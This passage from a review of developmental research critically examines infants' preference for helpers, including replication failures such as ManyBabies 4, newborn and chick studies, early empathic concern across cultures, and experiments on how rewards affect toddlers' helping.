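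Scarf and his colleagues tested this by changing when the climber bounced. Infants chose the helper when the climber bounced only after the helper's push, and the hinderer when it bounced only at the bottom of the hill, after the hinderer's push. When it bounced both times, they had no preference.

Hamlin replied that Scarf's version had also changed the climber's eyes. The original climber kept looking up the hill, but Scarf's had loose eyes that could roll, so infants could not easily tell where it wanted to go or whether pushing it uphill helped it. In experiments published in 2015, she removed the bounce and fixed the climber's eyes on the summit, and infants preferred the helper. When she left the eyes loose, the preference disappeared.

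This is a good reply to the claim that bouncing explains everything, and the box and ball shows support it because they do not depend on a bounce. However, loose eyes might explain why infants would be indifferent, but not why they would prefer a hinderer, so the bounce must have had some influence on Scarf's results. If the preference depends on the angle of a wooden puppet's eyes, researchers could easily eliminate it by accident, which makes failed replications difficult to interpret.

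### Small studies and large effects

Several attempts to replicate these findings failed. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to repeat the box experiment, in which 75 per cent of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper. A different team ran each attempt, and neither found the preference, although the first team followed the original methods as closely as it could. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with 14- to 16-month-olds, using animated video and detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. Half of the infants, 16 out of 32, reached for the helper.

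A single failure with 32 infants is limited evidence. Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian combined the experiments available by 2018 and found that 68 per cent of infants chose the prosocial character. Successful experiments are more likely to be published than unsuccessful ones, and when they corrected for this publication bias, the figure fell to 64 per cent. They also found that smaller studies tended to report larger preferences, and that results depended partly on the laboratory.

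Small studies can exaggerate an effect even if the researchers are honest. Suppose that 64 per cent of infants prefer helpers, and that a researcher tests 16 of them. By the usual statistical standard, the result counts as a finding only if at least 13 infants, or 81 per cent, choose the helper. Only about one experiment in eight would produce that result. If only those experiments are published, readers will see a preference of at least 81 per cent when the true one is 64. The correction that Margoni and Surian applied is meant to undo this exaggeration, but it relies on guesses about unpublished experiments. A better solution is to run one very large experiment and commit to publishing it whatever the result.

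### ManyBabies 4

Researchers founded the ManyBabies Consortium in 2015 to repeat important infant experiments in many laboratories at once. Its fourth project repeated the hill experiment, and *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports the results. Hamlin co-wrote the paper, so the project was not solely the work of outside critics.

The 37 laboratories, on five continents, tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months. They had published their plan in advance and all followed the same procedure. Infants watched the hill show on video and then chose a character by reaching for it. In the social condition, the characters pushed a climber trying to get up the hill; in the non-social condition, they pushed an inanimate object.

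In the social condition, 49.34 per cent of infants chose the helper, and in the non-social condition, 55.85 per cent chose the character who pushed the object up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. The small difference was in the wrong direction for Hamlin's original claim, since a larger share of infants chose the upward pusher when there was nobody to help.

About 150 of the roughly 300 infants in the social condition chose the helper. If the true preference were 64 per cent, about 190 should have done so. In a sample of this size, a true preference of 53 or 54 per cent could easily produce this result by chance, but one of 64 per cent could not plausibly do so, let alone the 93 per cent that Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom found across their two age groups.

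The project's analysis included only 567 of the 1,018 infants. The 44 per cent exclusion rate is high even for research on babies. It would matter most if the excluded infants were the ones who preferred helpers, though it is hard to see why they would be. But the high rate could also mean that infants found the procedure difficult to sit through, and those who finished may have been tired or distracted when they chose.

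Habituation offers one way to check whether infants were following the events, since an infant who never lost interest may not have finished making sense of them. The researchers tested whether infants who had habituated chose differently from those who had not, and *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025) revises the paper's description of this test. With the two conditions given equal weight, habituation had no reliable effect on which character infants chose. The correction leaves the project's conclusions unchanged. However, the evidence against an effect was weak, because the data were only 1.73 times as likely if habituation made no difference as if it did. The test also looked for an effect across both conditions, whereas defending the original finding would require infants who had habituated to prefer the helper in the social condition in particular.

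The project's researchers suggest that the preference may be weaker than previously thought, may not exist, or may develop later. The last possibility is not a very promising defence of the hill experiment, because Schlingloff and colleagues also found no preference in infants aged 14 to 16 months. It would also do little to support the moral-core account, which requires the preference to appear before infants have had much chance to learn it.

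Schlingloff and colleagues and ManyBabies 4 both showed infants videos and found no preference for the helper, and the use of video might be the reason. In the original experiments, infants watched solid wooden puppets move in front of them and were then offered the same puppets. An infant who watches a screen has to recognise that the object now within reach is the character from the video. But infants in the experiments by Salvadori and colleagues watched live puppets and also showed no preference, so a live show does not guarantee one.

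More generally, reaching may be a poor measure at this age. Infants in ManyBabies 4 had no clear preference in either condition, so the experiment does not show that the procedure could have detected one. It would have helped to add a third condition in which infants chose between two objects when researchers already knew which they liked better. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, the consortium concludes from a decade of projects that larger samples cannot fix some limitations of current methods.

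I would not expect anyone to find the original effect again at its original size.

 ManyBabies 4 tested only the hill show, however, and a smaller preference may survive in others.

### Eleven-month-olds and a stolen ball

Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, ran a preregistered study over Zoom. They showed infants recordings of the ball show because Margoni and Surian had found a stronger preference there than in the box show. After watching one puppet return the ball and another take it away, infants looked more at the helper. This suggests that video alone does not eliminate the preference. But these infants were older than those in ManyBabies 4, saw a different story and did not have to reach for anything, so any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

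Woo and colleagues also point out that meta-analyses still find an overall preference for prosocial characters even when they include failed replications. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because one of the two analyses they cite, Margoni and Surian's, was published in 2018, too early to include either Schlingloff and colleagues or ManyBabies 4.

Their other two experiments showed a limit to what infants can do. In one, a puppet behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once. In one of the planned analyses, infants looked more at the puppet that had been kinder overall, but not in the others. When the inconsistent act came first instead of last, infants showed no sign of a preference. People are inconsistent in daily life too. A father who usually returns a dropped toy sometimes puts it away. An ability to evaluate others that fails after one exception in five would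 not be much use to an infant at home, though the infants may have failed because of memory rather than evaluation.

### Five-day-old babies

*Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, a 2025 paper by Geraci, Surian, Hamlin and colleagues, describes three experiments with babies about five days old at a hospital in Catania, Sicily. Each baby sat on a parent's lap and saw two animations playing side by side for a minute. The animations then swapped sides and played for another minute.

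The characters were plain grey balls without faces. In the first experiment, one side of the screen showed a ball approaching another, and the other side showed it backing away. Babies looked at the approach for 44.5 seconds on average and at the avoidance for 25.1 seconds. In the second experiment, a ball twice moved up a simplified hill and slid back. A second ball then pushed it to the top in one animation and to the bottom in the other. Babies looked at helping for 45.6 seconds and at hindering for 30.1 seconds, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at helping.

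Each experiment also had a non-social condition with 18 other babies. The second ball moved as before, but the first never moved by itself, so there was nobody to approach or help. Overall, these babies had no reliable preference.

The third experiment repeated the helping and hindering animations with 18 new babies, following a plan registered in advance. Again, 14 of the 18 looked longer at helping. Geraci and colleagues had also planned to repeat the non-social condition, but the first author changed universities and lost access to newborns. The same team has therefore replicated the looking preference once, but no one has yet replicated the evidence that it depends on a social interaction.

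That evidence is less clear than the overall averages suggest. In the first minute of the second experiment, newborns in the non-social condition looked at the ball being pushed down for 22.8 seconds and the ball being pushed up for 12.9 seconds, the opposite preference from newborns who saw helping. This makes it unlikely that newborns in the social condition just liked upward pushing, but it also shows that plain movement can shift their gaze as much as a supposedly social event can. The control also removed all of the first ball's own movement, so we cannot tell from it whether newborns were responding to a goal or to how the two balls moved in relation to each other.

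Even if the finding holds up, looking longer at a puppet does not show that an infant approves of it, since people also stare at things they dislike, such as car crashes. Researchers interpret long looks differently depending on the experiment. Woo and colleagues took longer looking at one of two puppets as a preference for it, but planned to take longer looking after a puppet changed its behaviour as a sign of surprise. Newborns also look longer at a face than at a scrambled face, and nobody interprets that as a moral judgment.

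Geraci and colleagues measured newborns' attention to whole events as they happened, not a choice between a helper and a hinderer. They did not then show each baby the helper and the hinderer standing still, which would have tested whether the baby had formed an opinion of either. A baby could find the helping animation more interesting without having any attitude to the ball that helped.

Geraci and colleagues accept that newborns' preference may be social rather than moral. The second ball joins in with what the first is doing in the helping animation and opposes it in the hindering one, and newborns may like to watch things that act in step. The researchers suggest that the visual system may pick out such interactions without reasoning about the balls' goals.

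A preference in five-day-olds would still be an important discovery, because neither reward nor association explains it easily. Five-day-olds have seen people approach and move away, but the people who approach them prick their heels as well as feed them, and they have hardly had a chance to see one person help another up a slope. An inherited bias towards certain kinds of interaction explains the preference well, and the social-drive account proposes this sort of starting point.

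The newborn study does not confirm the hill experiment, because babies could notice helping at five days without preferring helpers at six months. In that case, both the newborn result and the null result from ManyBabies 4 would be correct. The newborn result may also be a fluke. It comes from groups of 18 babies in one hospital, and the hill experiment looked even more convincing when it was based on groups of 12 and 16.

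### Can an infant learn to prefer helpers?

In their 2022 paper "Moral masters or moral apprentices?", Deon Benton and Crystal Lapan offered an alternative explanation based on learning. They used a connectionist model, a computer simulation in which simple units pass signals through connections whose strengths change with experience. The model developed a preference for helpers through general-purpose learning, without a moral core.

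The model gives the associative account limited support. It shows that a preference like the one Hamlin reported does not require inherited moral knowledge, which undermines any argument that infants must have such knowledge because they could not have learned so much so soon. It does not establish that infants actually learn this way, because a simulation's results depend on the input its designers choose, which may be quite different from an infant's experience.

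Age could help separate the two explanations. If infants learn the preference, it should be missing at birth and grow as they see more of other people. The newborn study counts against that view if newborns are doing an early version of what older infants do. ManyBabies 4 is a problem for any explanation, because the preference may be much weaker than earlier studies suggested.

### Chicks that had never seen another animal

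Researchers can hatch a chick in the dark and control the first thing it sees. Geraci and colleagues describe two experiments on female chicks that had no relevant visual experience. In one, the chicks preferred to approach moving figures of chickens facing each other over figures standing back to back. The other suggests that chicks avoid an aggressor more than they avoid its victim.

These experiments on chicks come closer than any study of infants to ruling out learning, at least by sight. They show that a vertebrate can distinguish between kinds of social interaction before it has seen any. But humans and chickens are only distantly related, and a chick, which walks and feeds itself soon after hatching, needs this ability sooner than a baby who cannot yet lift her head.

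A chick also has a non-moral reason to avoid an aggressor, which might peck it next. The same could be true of the three-month-olds in Hamlin's experiments, who avoided looking at hinderers more than they sought out helpers. An inherited wariness of anyone who shoves others would protect an infant long before she could think that shoving was wrong.

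## Infants' concern for a person in distress

An infant can prefer a helpful puppet without being concerned when someone gets hurt. To test for this concern, researchers pretend to be in pain in front of infants.

### Pretending to be hurt

Davidov and her colleagues used a typical version of the method with infants in Jerusalem. An experimenter sat in front of the infant, pretended to hurt her knee and acted as if she were in pain for a minute, strongly at first and then less so. She avoided the infant's eyes because eye contact would have prompted a response, and the mother did not intervene. Then the experimenter smiled and said she was fine again. At another point in the visit, the mother did the same, pretending to have hurt her finger with a toy.

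Observers scored videos of the infants from 0 to 3 on four scales. For concern, they looked for a sober or sad face, or a furrowed brow, turned towards the victim. For inquiry, they looked for attempts to find out what was wrong, such as glancing back and forth between the adult's face and her knee. For personal distress, fussing scored 1 and full crying scored 3. For prosocial behaviour, a quick pat scored 1 and a big hug scored 2.

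An adult absorbed in her own pain also stops smiling at the infant and responding to him. He might frown because she is acting strangely, or pat her to regain her attention, rather than out of concern. Researchers therefore need a control condition in which the adult ignores the infant but seems fine. If infants frown and pat only when the adult seems hurt, being ignored can't be the reason they do it.

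### When concern begins

Psychoanalysts and followers of the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget thought young children were too egocentric to feel concern. Zahn-Waxler, in *Becoming Compassionate*, connects this belief with a wider twentieth-century view of people as selfish and pleasure-seeking. Hoffman thought concern began earlier, but still after his first-year stage of contagious distress. He thought infants could feel sorry for someone else only once they understood that they were separate from other people, around the middle of the second year. Psychologists usually test for this understanding by secretly putting a red mark on a child's nose and standing her in front of a mirror. If she touches her own nose, they conclude that she recognises herself.

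In an influential 1992 study of children in their second year, Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues collected reports from home of how children reacted to other people's distress, and had strangers simulate pain in front of the children at 18, 21 and 24 months. Children's concern and attempts to help were linked to recognising themselves in the mirror, as Hoffman's theory predicts. But his theory had also led researchers to start with one-year-olds, so they could not have found concern in younger infants.

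In *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months*, Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler (2011) observed how 37 infants responded to their mothers pretending to be hurt and to a video of a distressed baby. The infants showed modest concern before their first birthday, and it grew gradually afterwards. Attempts to help were rare in the first year and became much more common in the second. The study had no neutral adult for comparison, so the younger infants may have been reacting to a mother who had stopped responding.

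Davidov and her colleagues added a neutral comparison and began with infants at three months old. They visited 165 infants and saw most of them again at 6, 12 and 18 months. The infants saw the two pretend injuries and a video of a baby crying. For comparison, each mother read aloud from a school science textbook without looking at her infant, and the infants watched a video of a baby babbling.

At three months, infants averaged 0.64 out of 3 for concern when someone was in distress and 0.25 in the neutral episodes. At six months, the averages were 1.02 and 0.27. Personal distress was low at both ages and no higher when someone was suffering than when nobody was, contrary to what Hoffman's first stage implies. Concern then rose slowly to 1.29 by 18 months. No infant helped or comforted the person at three or six months, but 14 per cent did at 12 months and 41 per cent did at 18 months.

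The coders could hear which episode they were scoring, which might have led them to see concern where they expected it. To check this, Davidov and her colleagues gave another coder silent clips of six-month-olds without saying what the infants were watching. This coder still rated concern much higher in the distress episodes. The researchers did not repeat the check at three months, when the difference between episodes was smallest.

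Many infants also smiled at the person in distress. At three months, 69 per cent smiled during at least one of the three episodes. Some of these smiles looked like confusion and others like attempts to get the person to play, though reading a three-month-old's face takes a lot of interpretation. Infants who smiled were no less concerned than the rest, so the smiles are poor evidence of indifference.

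### Crying compared with laughing

In *When do children begin to care for others?* (2024), Paulus, Becher and colleagues argue that young infants might furrow their brows at anything sudden and emotional. A woman reading a textbook may therefore be a poor control for a woman who has just hurt her knee, because she is much duller to watch. The researchers followed 127 infants from 6 to 18 months of age and used a livelier control, in which an experimenter pretended to read a funny book and laughed out loud for a minute.

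At six months, infants' concern scores averaged 0.32 when a woman seemed hurt and 0.15 when she laughed. By 18 months, the average had risen to about 1.2 when she seemed hurt and fallen almost to zero when she laughed. Most of the increase in concern came after ten months. At ten months, infants made more effort to investigate the woman when she laughed than when she seemed hurt.

Paulus and colleagues conclude that true concern emerges in the second year. They argue that a difference of less than a fifth of a point amounts to faint movements of the brow and mouth. They also found that six-month-olds who scored higher for concern scored higher for personal distress, though this link was gone by ten months. If an infant's concern for the experimenter and for the mother both came from a general capacity to care, one should predict the other, but concern for the experimenter did not predict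 concern for the mother until 18 months.

The six-month-olds reacted a little more to pain than to the laughing woman, who is a good control for surprise. But this comparison cannot distinguish concern from contagion, because a baby who merely catches sadness would also look sad at crying and not at laughter. The overlap between concern and personal distress makes contagion the more likely explanation at six months, at least for some of the infants. Davidov and her colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their study, concern and personal distress were unrelated or negatively related, and concern was consistent across different victims from three months. Both teams were careful and used almost the same scoring scheme, and scoring more facial expressions probably cannot settle the disagreement.

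The two studies' findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that infants reacted weakly to suffering in their first six months and that this reaction grew gradually, rather than switching from one stage to the next. The data also gave little support to Hoffman's mechanism. In Paulus and colleagues' data, self-recognition at 18 months had no reliable link with concern for the experimenter, and its link with concern for the mother was significant only in a one-tailed test, which does not test for an effect in the opposite direction.

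Later behaviour might show whether the early frowns expressed concern. In Davidov's study, infants who scored a point higher for concern at six months had nearly three times the odds of helping or comforting someone at 18 months. These infants might simply have been more sociable and later done more of everything. Hay, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, found a similar pattern at experimental birthday parties in Cardiff. Among one-year-olds who did not know each other, those who did more for the other children were also more aggressive towards them. But sociability does not explain Davidov's result well, because infants who tried to engage the victim by smiling were no more likely to help later. A bigger worry is that concern at 12 months did not reliably predict helping at 18 months, although it was measured closer to the helping.

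### Infants in Uganda, England, Germany and India

Nearly all of this research comes from cities in rich countries. Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues (2025), in *Early empathy development*, repeated the pretend injuries with 44 infants in villages at the edge of a Ugandan rainforest and 49 in and around the English city of York. Most of the Ugandan families lived by subsistence farming, and siblings, neighbours and other relatives helped look after the infants. The Ugandan mothers valued obedience and relationships more than the York mothers did, and earlier anthropologists had described mothers in such communities as emotionally reserved with their infants.

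The researchers tested the same infants at 9 and 18 months. At both ages, the mother hit her finger with a toy hammer or pinched it in a clipboard. At 18 months, a local experimenter also did this on a different day. Some of the British adults bumped into furniture instead. British adults said "Ouch!" and Ugandan adults gasped or sucked in air. The adult then rubbed the sore place and looked back and forth between it and the infant. After about 30 seconds she said, "Look, I hurt myself!" In the control condition she had the same accident but gave only a mild "Ooh!", kept a neutral face and did not respond to the infant.

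| Infants who responded to the hurt adult | Uganda | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned face, mother, 9 months | 37% | 25% |
| Concerned face, mother, 18 months | 54% | 43% |
| Concerned face, experimenter, 18 months | 44% | 48% |
| Comforted mother, 9 months | 16% | 9% |
| Comforted mother, 18 months | 37% | 25% |
| Comforted experimenter, 18 months | 12% | 7% |

Across both countries and both ages, infants showed a concerned face in only five control trials and offered comfort in only four. The researchers had not expected nine-month-olds to comfort anyone, but ten did.

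The comparison with a neutral adult is strong at nine months, because she looked at the infant in the same pattern as the hurt adult. It is weaker at 18 months, because the neutral adult read a piece of paper or examined her nails, while the hurt adult kept looking at the child and eventually asked him to look at her. A toddler might approach someone who seems to want something from him without caring that she is in pain. Vreden and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that partly addresses this problem, in which 18-month-olds showed concern for an adult who had come to harm but gave no sign of distress. That result also makes contagion a less complete explanation at that age, since the toddlers had no distress to catch.

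Comforting became more common with age in both countries, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two in how often it happened. But the Ugandan infants comforted more often on every measure, and the sample was so small that the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

Vreden and colleagues did find a difference in timing. Of the 30 infants who comforted somebody at 18 months, 77 per cent of the British infants did so before the adult said she was hurt, and 69 per cent of the Ugandan infants did so afterwards. The researchers suggest that Ugandan infants may learn to respond to explicit statements because their families show less emotion and expect more obedience. They did not measure how the families behaved, so this is a guess. The procedure could also have contributed. British mothers heard their timing cues through an earpiece, while a researcher quietly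 told the Ugandan mothers what to do next, which may have distracted their infants.

Joscha Kärtner, Heidi Keller and Nandita Chaudhary had made a similar comparison in 2010, with 19-month-olds in urban Germany and urban India who saw an adult upset over a broken toy. Children in both places became distressed themselves and also tried to comfort the adult or fetch help. The two groups did not differ significantly, although their mothers had different child-rearing goals. The researchers combined concern and comforting into a single score, which could have hidden a difference in one of them.

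By the age of five, cultural differences are easier to find. When five-year-olds in Germany, Israel, Malaysia and Indonesia saw an adult upset over a broken toy, they showed about equally intense concern, but the Malaysian and Indonesian children were more distressed themselves and helped less. The social-drive account predicts similar early feelings and later differences in behaviour, but the same pattern would also appear if culture takes time to influence children.

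### From "early and similar" to "innate"

Concern appears in the first year in places as different as York and rural Uganda. As with contagious crying, infants could have learned it from a shared experience, because people in both places comfort crying babies. A nine-month-old has been picked up, patted and soothed thousands of times, and even a three-month-old has been comforted a great deal.

Markus Paulus makes this argument in *Developmental psychology*, a summary of the Munich study published by his university, LMU. He says that no child could survive without sensitive caregivers and that children learn from them how to deal with negative emotions. The summary concludes that empathic concern is "socially acquired" and not innate. That conclusion goes too far in the other direction, because the fact that every infant has had a chance to learn concern does not show that any infant learned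 it.

On the associative account, infants learn from being comforted that hugs soothe them, so an infant upset by someone's pain might hug that person mainly to feel better. If so, infants who are visibly upset should do the most comforting. But in the Munich study, infants who were more distressed by their mother's pain at 10 and 14 months comforted her *less*, and distress had no clear relation to comforting the experimenter. Davidov and her colleagues also found that personal distress did not predict later helping. Perhaps crying infants are too upset to help, while others give comfort to relieve a milder unease, too slight for observers to notice. Still, relief from one's own distress looks like a poor explanation of most early comforting.

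An infant could instead learn to comfort people by copying others. He has seen people pat someone who cries, so he does the same. This would explain how infants know what to do, and why comforting develops so much later than the concerned face. It would not show whether an infant wants the crying to stop, or explain why he would. The social-drive account explains why he would by supposing that another person's suffering matters to infants before they know how to relieve it. Reinforcement alone explains the pat more easily than the concerned face, because adults may well reward a pat with a smile but have no obvious reason to reward a three-month-old for frowning.

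### What responsive parenting does

If being cared for creates concern for others, infants with more responsive parents should show more concern. The Munich researchers filmed mothers playing with their six-month-olds and rated how well the mothers noticed and responded to the infants' signals. Infants' concern for the experimenter grew more between 10 and 14 months if their mothers had higher ratings.

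That was one of six tests, covering three intervals and two victims, and the other five found no reliable effect of sensitivity. The interval is also awkward to rely on because the researchers, to save effort, tested half of the infants at 10 months and the other half at 14, so every infant's change between those ages was a statistical estimate. Between 14 and 18 months, easily upset infants with more sensitive mothers gained less concern than the researchers expected. These results hardly justify the university's summary, which calls parental sensitivity "key".

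Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between maternal and infant empathy*, report a stronger pattern in 33 Chinese infants aged 11 to 30 months. Mothers who described themselves as more empathic responded better to their infants, and those infants showed more empathy when an adult pretended to be hurt. Statistically, responsive parenting accounted for the whole link between maternal and infant empathy. But Liu and colleagues rated parent and child on a single visit, and a sociable infant may make his mother more responsive. Age could also explain some of the results, because a two-and-a-half-year-old is both easier to play with and more likely to offer comfort than a baby of 11 months. Mothers also share genes with their infants, and no study of ordinary families can separate the effects of genes from those of parenting.

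"Responsive parenting" may also be too broad a category. In *Which Aspects of Parenting Predict the Development of Empathic Concern During Infancy?*, Orlitsky, Davidov and colleagues distinguish responding to an infant's distress, responding to the infant's other signals, and showing affection when the infant is content. Earlier studies often combined these, though a mother who is engaging during play could be slow to come when her infant cries. If infants learn concern from being comforted, her response to crying should matter most. In that case the Munich team, who rated mothers during eight minutes of play with toys, would have measured the wrong behavior.

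A better test would be an experiment in which researchers taught a randomly chosen group of parents to respond more quickly to crying, then checked whether their infants later showed more concern than other infants. Researchers can also study a harsher difference in parenting that occurs naturally, by comparing toddlers whose parents abuse them with toddlers whose parents do not.

### Comforting mothers and strangers

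Infants are about as concerned for a stranger as for their mother, but they comfort their mother far more. In Jerusalem, 37 per cent of 18-month-olds tried to help or comfort their mother, and only 10 per cent did so for the experimenter. Vreden and colleagues found a similar gap in both countries. None of their 18-month-olds comforted both women, so a single act of comforting is weak evidence of a general concern for people. This result does not show that each infant comforts only one kind of person, because comforting was so rare that only about two infants would have comforted both women by chance.

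Shyness could explain the gap, since infants may hesitate to hug a stranger. They have also had more practice comforting their mothers and may know what works. Davidov and her colleagues mention a third possibility, that mothers have rewarded their infants' earlier pats and hugs with smiles, praise and affection. If so, concern could be unlearned while the habit of acting on it depends heavily on reward. None of these studies recorded what parents did when an infant first held out a toy to someone who was crying.

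## Toddlers who help, and what rewards do to helping

Most experiments on early helping use small practical problems instead of injuries, because researchers can control whether a stranger rewards a toddler for picking up a pen but can't know how often his mother has smiled at his pats and hugs. Psychologists call it instrumental helping when a child helps someone who can't finish a task alone. If reward and punishment produce all instrumental helping, as the reinforcement-only account claims, toddlers should help more when an adult rewards them and gradually stop when nobody does.

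### Dropped markers and closed cabinets

In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) gave 24 infants aged 18 months a chance to help a man they had just met. In one of ten tasks, he dropped a marker and tried unsuccessfully to reach it. In another, he walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines. In a third, a spoon fell into a box and he tried to reach it through a small hole, unaware of a flap on the side.

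Infants enjoy picking things up and opening doors, so each task had a control version in which the man didn't need help. For example, he threw the marker down on purpose, or bumped into the cabinet while lifting the magazines on top of it. Each infant saw five tasks with the problem and five without it, so for every task the researchers could compare 12 infants who saw the man in difficulty with 12 who did not.

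For the first ten seconds the man looked only at the object. Then he began to glance at the infant, and after another ten seconds he named the problem ("My marker!"). He never asked for help, and he did not praise or reward the infant for helping.

In six of the ten tasks, infants did the helpful thing reliably more often when the man had a problem. Twenty-two of the 24 infants helped at least once. They took about five seconds on average to help, and 84 per cent of their helping came before the man had looked at them.

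Helping at least once in five tasks is an easy standard to meet, however, and in four tasks the infants did no better than the control group. Some of the problems may have been hard to understand. But Dahl and Killen point out that infants in such experiments often help on one trial and play on the next, even when they understand the problem and helping would take very little effort.

The control versions show that the infants were responding to the man's difficulty and not just tidying up. They don't show how the infants came to respond that way. Warneken and Tomasello argue that 18-month-olds are too young to have had much verbal encouragement to help, and that many of the tasks would have been new to them. The novelty of the tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because a child who has learned to hand things to people doesn't need to be taught separately to hand over a marker.

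The researchers also tested three young chimpanzees raised by humans. All three fetched objects for a familiar caretaker more often when she was reaching for them than when she wasn't, but they didn't reliably help with other kinds of problem. Nobody had rewarded them for fetching out-of-reach objects, though people had rewarded them for handing over objects they were already holding. That is half of the same act, and it is hard to find a child or chimpanzee who helps and has had no relevant training.

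### Paying toddlers with cubes

Two years later, the same researchers varied the reward in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*. They randomly assigned 36 German children to three groups of 12. In the experiment, a woman at a desk dropped pens, paper balls and similar things, and reached for them while making sounds of effort.

In the first phase, the woman offered the children in one group a toy cube as she reached, and gave them the cube if they helped, saying "For this, you get a cube." The children wanted cubes because they had just seen a machine that jingled when a cube slid through it. She thanked the children in the second group by name and said that what they had done was really nice. With the third group, she just took the object and carried on. The phase ended once a child had helped five times.

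In the second phase, every child had nine more chances to help and got neither cubes nor thanks. Children in a pilot study had helped almost every time, so the researchers made helping harder by putting a toy instrument with lights and melodies in the opposite corner. On 73 per cent of trials the child was playing with it until just before the object fell, and had to leave it to help.

| What the woman gave for helping in the first phase | Average trials needed to help five times | Helping in the second phase |
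|---|---|---|
| A cube | 6.2 | 53% |
| Thanks and praise | 5.3 | 81% |
| Nothing | 6.1 | 89% |

The cubes made no visible difference while the woman was giving them out, though children who help on five trials out of six have little room to improve. Once she stopped, the children who had received cubes helped much less than either of the other groups. Two of them stopped helping altogether, but those two do not account for the whole difference, because the other ten must have helped on an average of only about 64 per cent of trials.

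The children who got nothing are just as hard to explain with reinforcement alone. They had about 15 chances to help and were never thanked or rewarded, yet by the end they were leaving a good toy to help nearly nine times out of ten. A reinforcement theorist could reply that habits built on occasional reward survive long stretches without it, which is why gamblers keep playing through a losing streak, and that 15 trials may be too few to end such a habit. This reply depends on what happens at home, because someone must have built the habit before the children reached the laboratory.

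### What the fall in helping shows

Warneken and Tomasello attribute the fall to the overjustification effect, in which rewarding people for an activity reduces their later interest in doing it unrewarded. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published the best-known demonstration in 1973. They studied children aged three to five who enjoyed drawing. Those who had drawn to get a reward were later less keen to draw than those who had drawn without expecting one.

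One explanation is that people infer their motives partly from their circumstances. A child who draws for a prize concludes that the prize is her reason for drawing, so when there is no prize she sees no reason to draw. Another is that rewards make people feel controlled. Both may require more complex thinking than a 20-month-old can manage, and Warneken and Tomasello suggest more simply that the child comes to see helping as merely a way to get a cube.

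All these explanations require the child to have already had a motive for the reward to displace. The fall in helping is therefore evidence that toddlers want to help before anyone rewards them, but not that they inherited the wish. Rewards also reduced children's drawing, and few people would suppose that natural selection gave children a specific desire to draw. A toddler who had come to enjoy helping because it pleased her parents would also have a motive that cubes could displace. Warneken and Tomasello conclude that upbringing encourages or hinders a tendency it did not create, but the experiment can't show whether upbringing created the tendency or only encouraged it.

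A reinforcement theorist could also deny that the children's motives had changed, and point instead to what psychologists call contrast. An animal used to a large reward often works less hard for a small one than an animal that has only ever had the small one. The experiment seems well suited to producing this effect, because the woman announced a trade and then stopped honouring it. Contrast could explain why the rewarded children fell well below the level of those who never got cubes, whereas ordinary extinction, the fading of a behaviour that is no longer rewarded, would only bring them back down to it. The children who lost praise also helped slightly less than those who had never had any, as contrast would predict, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

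Contrast explains the fall well, but it doesn't show that reinforcement alone accounts for helping. For contrast to be the explanation, helping must still have brought some smaller reward after the cubes stopped, or the group that got nothing would have had no reason to go on. Perhaps the children enjoyed the woman's attention or liked seeing her carry on with her work. Either would be a social reward, and the reinforcement theorist would have to show that it got its value from food, warmth or something similar.

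Satiation is less convincing. All three groups had helped five times, so they should have been equally tired of helping. If five cubes had left the first group tired of toys that make noise, the musical instruments should have tempted them less than they tempted the other groups, leaving them freer to help. The first group might have been more tired in general, if playing with the cubes made their sessions longer.

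A fourth group would separate these possibilities. The woman would give these children the same number of cubes, but as presents unrelated to helping, and then stop. This group should also help less if the rewarded children helped less because they missed the cubes or were tired, but not if the rewarded children had come to think of helping as something done for a reward.

Repeating the original cube experiment is more urgent, because its groups were as small as those in the hill experiment that ManyBabies 4 failed to reproduce. Direct repetitions with toddlers are hard to find. The closest study is *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016), in which three-year-olds could give up some of their own things to make a division equal. Beeler-Duden and Vaish report in *Feeling good and feeling thankful* that children who had received material rewards for doing this were later less willing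 to do it than children who had received social rewards or none. Warneken and Tomasello also cite a 1989 study in which rewards reduced later helping in children aged six to twelve.

A student thesis by Zapata (2024), *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, repeated the design with four-year-olds and found that none of the rewarded children stopped cooperating afterwards. Zapata describes this as consistent with the original study, which is odd because two of the rewarded toddlers in that study did stop, and its main finding was that the rewarded group as a whole helped less.

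Even if the effect is real, it may apply only to willing children. Thirteen children never took part in the first phase because they clung to a parent or wandered around without helping, and five more helped too rarely to go on to the second. Warneken and Tomasello accept that rewards might do some good when a child has little inclination to help, and that a shy child might need encouragement.

### Does the child want to help, or want the person helped?

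Toddlers who help without a reward might still want something in return, such as the adult's approval. A child who wants approval has to help the adult herself, but if she is concerned about the adult, it shouldn't matter to her who helps. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012), in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, used this difference to test the motives of 36 two-year-olds.

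Each child watched a film of a man stacking cans or drawing, shown on a screen that looked like the window of a small house. The man dropped his last can, or his crayon, and reached for it. A parent then carried the child into the house, where the man was still reaching for it in person. In one group the parent let go, and ten of the 12 children handed him the object both times. In the other two groups the parent held the child back. A second adult picked up the object in one group, and nobody did in the other.

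Before and after each visit, the child watched the same film of coloured bubbles while an eye tracker measured her pupils, which widen when a person is aroused. If nobody had helped the man, the children's pupils were 11 per cent wider after the visit than before it. They were 4 per cent wider if either the child or the other adult had helped.

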